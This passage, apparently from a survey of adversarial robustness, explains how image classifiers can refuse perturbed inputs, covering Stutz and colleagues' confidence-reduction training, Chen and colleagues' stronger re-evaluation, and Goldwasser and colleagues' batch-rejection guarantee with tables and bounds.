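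One result suggests the search sometimes fails. The TRADES network withstood AutoAttack on 89.3% of MNIST digits at 0.3, so a perfect search with a radius of 0.1 would give at least 89.3% at 0.4, but the measured figure was 86.7%. Either the 20-step search missed some label changes or the network is less robust at 0.3 than AutoAttack indicated.

### Teaching a network to lose confidence

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be confident of the right label throughout the budget, but gives it no lesson about larger perturbations. Stutz and colleagues teach it to become less certain as a perturbation grows, in the hope that the uncertainty will continue beyond the budget. During training, an attack looks for the perturbation δ within an L∞ budget ε that makes the network most confident in a wrong label. The network then learns to assign the attacked image these probabilities:

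λ × (everything on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (an equal share for every label),

where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰. With ten labels, the target for the correct label is 100% on a clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and about 10%, no better than a guess, from half the budget onwards.

The system refuses an image if its highest class probability is below a threshold, which is chosen so that the system refuses at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. A network that matched its training targets exactly would drop below 0.6 once a perturbation reached about 6% of the size limit. The refusals of tiny perturbations that Chen and colleagues measured therefore follow from the training targets.

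Stutz and colleagues trained only on L∞ perturbations, then tested on larger ones and on other kinds. The table gives the robust error, roughly the share of images on which an attacker can get a wrong label accepted. Each cell gives the error for standard adversarial training, then for the new method. Both can reject inputs. A perturbation's L1 size is the sum of its absolute changes.

| Perturbations allowed | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
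|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ as in training (0.3 on MNIST, otherwise 0.03) | 1.7% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 39.1% | 62.7% → 68.4% |
| L∞ of 0.4, otherwise 0.06 | 100% → 11.9% | 88.4% → 53.1% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| L2 of 3, otherwise 2 | 81.5% → 0.3% | 99.4% → 29.0% | 98.4% → 52.2% |
| L1 of 18, otherwise 24 | 24.6% → 1.8% | 99.5% → 31.7% | 98.4% → 58.8% |
| Any change to 15 pixels, otherwise 10 | 23.9% → 14.8% | 73.6% → 3.5% | 74.4% → 23.0% |

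Refusal generalized well to larger L∞ perturbations on MNIST, partly on SVHN and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The results for the other norms look better, but the L2 figures for the two colour datasets cannot be right. On images of this size, an L2 budget of 2 allows every perturbation with an L∞ size up to 0.03 and many more, yet the error on CIFAR-10 was 68.4% under the L∞ attacks and only 52.2% under the L2 attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this a hardness inversion, and it implies that the L2 attacks were too weak.

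Chen and colleagues later retrained the networks and attacked them again, trying several step sizes for each image. The table compares robust accuracy with detection under their attack and under the main attack that Stutz and colleagues had used.

| Data and L∞ budget | Earlier attack | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
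| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The claim that refusal extends to larger perturbations therefore holds on MNIST but not on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 38.2% to 8.8% mostly confirms an earlier result from Stutz and colleagues, who combined seven attacks and found an error of 92.4% at a similar perturbation limit. These experiments did not repeat the L2, L1 or few-pixel tests with the stronger attack.

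Stutz and colleagues also tried starting from random noise and adjusting it slightly to raise the network's confidence. Their system rejected all of these images on all three datasets, while a standard adversarially trained network accepted at least 72% on CIFAR-10. The noise lies very far from any training image, so in this case distance made detection easy. But the images show nothing recognisable, so they are not unrestricted adversarial examples.

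### A guarantee with no size limit

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds without a limit on perturbation size. The attacker can replace any number of incoming inputs with anything, and knows the training data, the classifier and the refusal method. One motivating example is spammers who get explicit images past a filter by making conspicuous changes, such as adding a large coloured rectangle.

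The defender first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples, then receives a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. The defender must examine the whole batch before deciding which inputs to reject, because an attacker who finds one accepted mistake can fill the batch with copies of it. A defender who judged each input alone would accept every copy, and the error rate would reach 100%.

The Rejectron algorithm looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the trained classifier h on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so the algorithm rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats this until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a chosen share η of the batch, counting only inputs that haven't been rejected.

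For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, and the correct label is "positive" inside one unknown interval and "negative" outside it. All the training points are negative, so h labels everything negative. If 200 test points fall between two neighbouring training points, the whole interval might lie in that gap and h could be wrong about all 200, so the defender refuses them. If only three test points fall in a gap, the defender can accept them, because the interval fits inside a single gap and can cause at most three errors.

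The same reasoning limits h's errors in general. If the true labelling rule belongs to the type of classifier under consideration, it agrees with h on every training example. If h were then wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share η of the batch, the algorithm could have picked the true rule as its next alternative and would not have stopped.

The limit on refusals of normal inputs comes instead from Rejectron never refusing a training example. Normal test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so with enough data, a sufficiently simple refusal rule that accepts every training example will also accept most normal test inputs.

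With probability at least 1 − p, accepted errors and refusals of normal inputs each amount to at most

η = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/p)

of the batch. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and p = 1%, the limit is 5.9%. Neural networks usually have a very large d. If d is a million, the limit doesn't fall below 100% until n exceeds about 50 million.

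The system may refuse at most a share η of normal inputs, but it may refuse any number of altered ones. If an attacker replaces 40% of the batch with altered inputs, the system may refuse all of them. An attacker who only wants to cause refusals can therefore succeed on every input they control.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the need for a budget elsewhere, because it defines success differently. Under robust accuracy with detection, the correct label for an attacked image is the original's label, so a system that answers "8" when the attacker has replaced a 3 with a genuine 8 has failed. Goldwasser and colleagues judge each input by its own label, so they count "8" as correct. Their guarantee also limits the share of errors in a batch, while a norm certificate protects a particular image against every permitted change.

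In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight handwritten letters, found one misclassified example of each, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies. They mixed the copies with ordinary letters to form a test set, then trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images. They rejected any image that the second classifier clearly identified as a test image. This kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low, although the theorem does not cover this simplified method. SelectiveNet, which processes each letter separately, accepted most of the copies and mislabelled them.

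The method needs a large batch of test inputs, which limits where it is useful. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, errors and refusals together cannot fall below a constant times √(d/m), where m is the smaller of the numbers of training and test inputs. More training data cannot make up for a small batch, so the guarantee is useless for a single image that must be classified immediately. It is better suited to a filter that a website runs daily on everything its users have uploaded.

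The guarantee also depends on the assumption that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. If the best one errs on 2% of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the rates of accepted errors and refused normal inputs will both stay below 5%.
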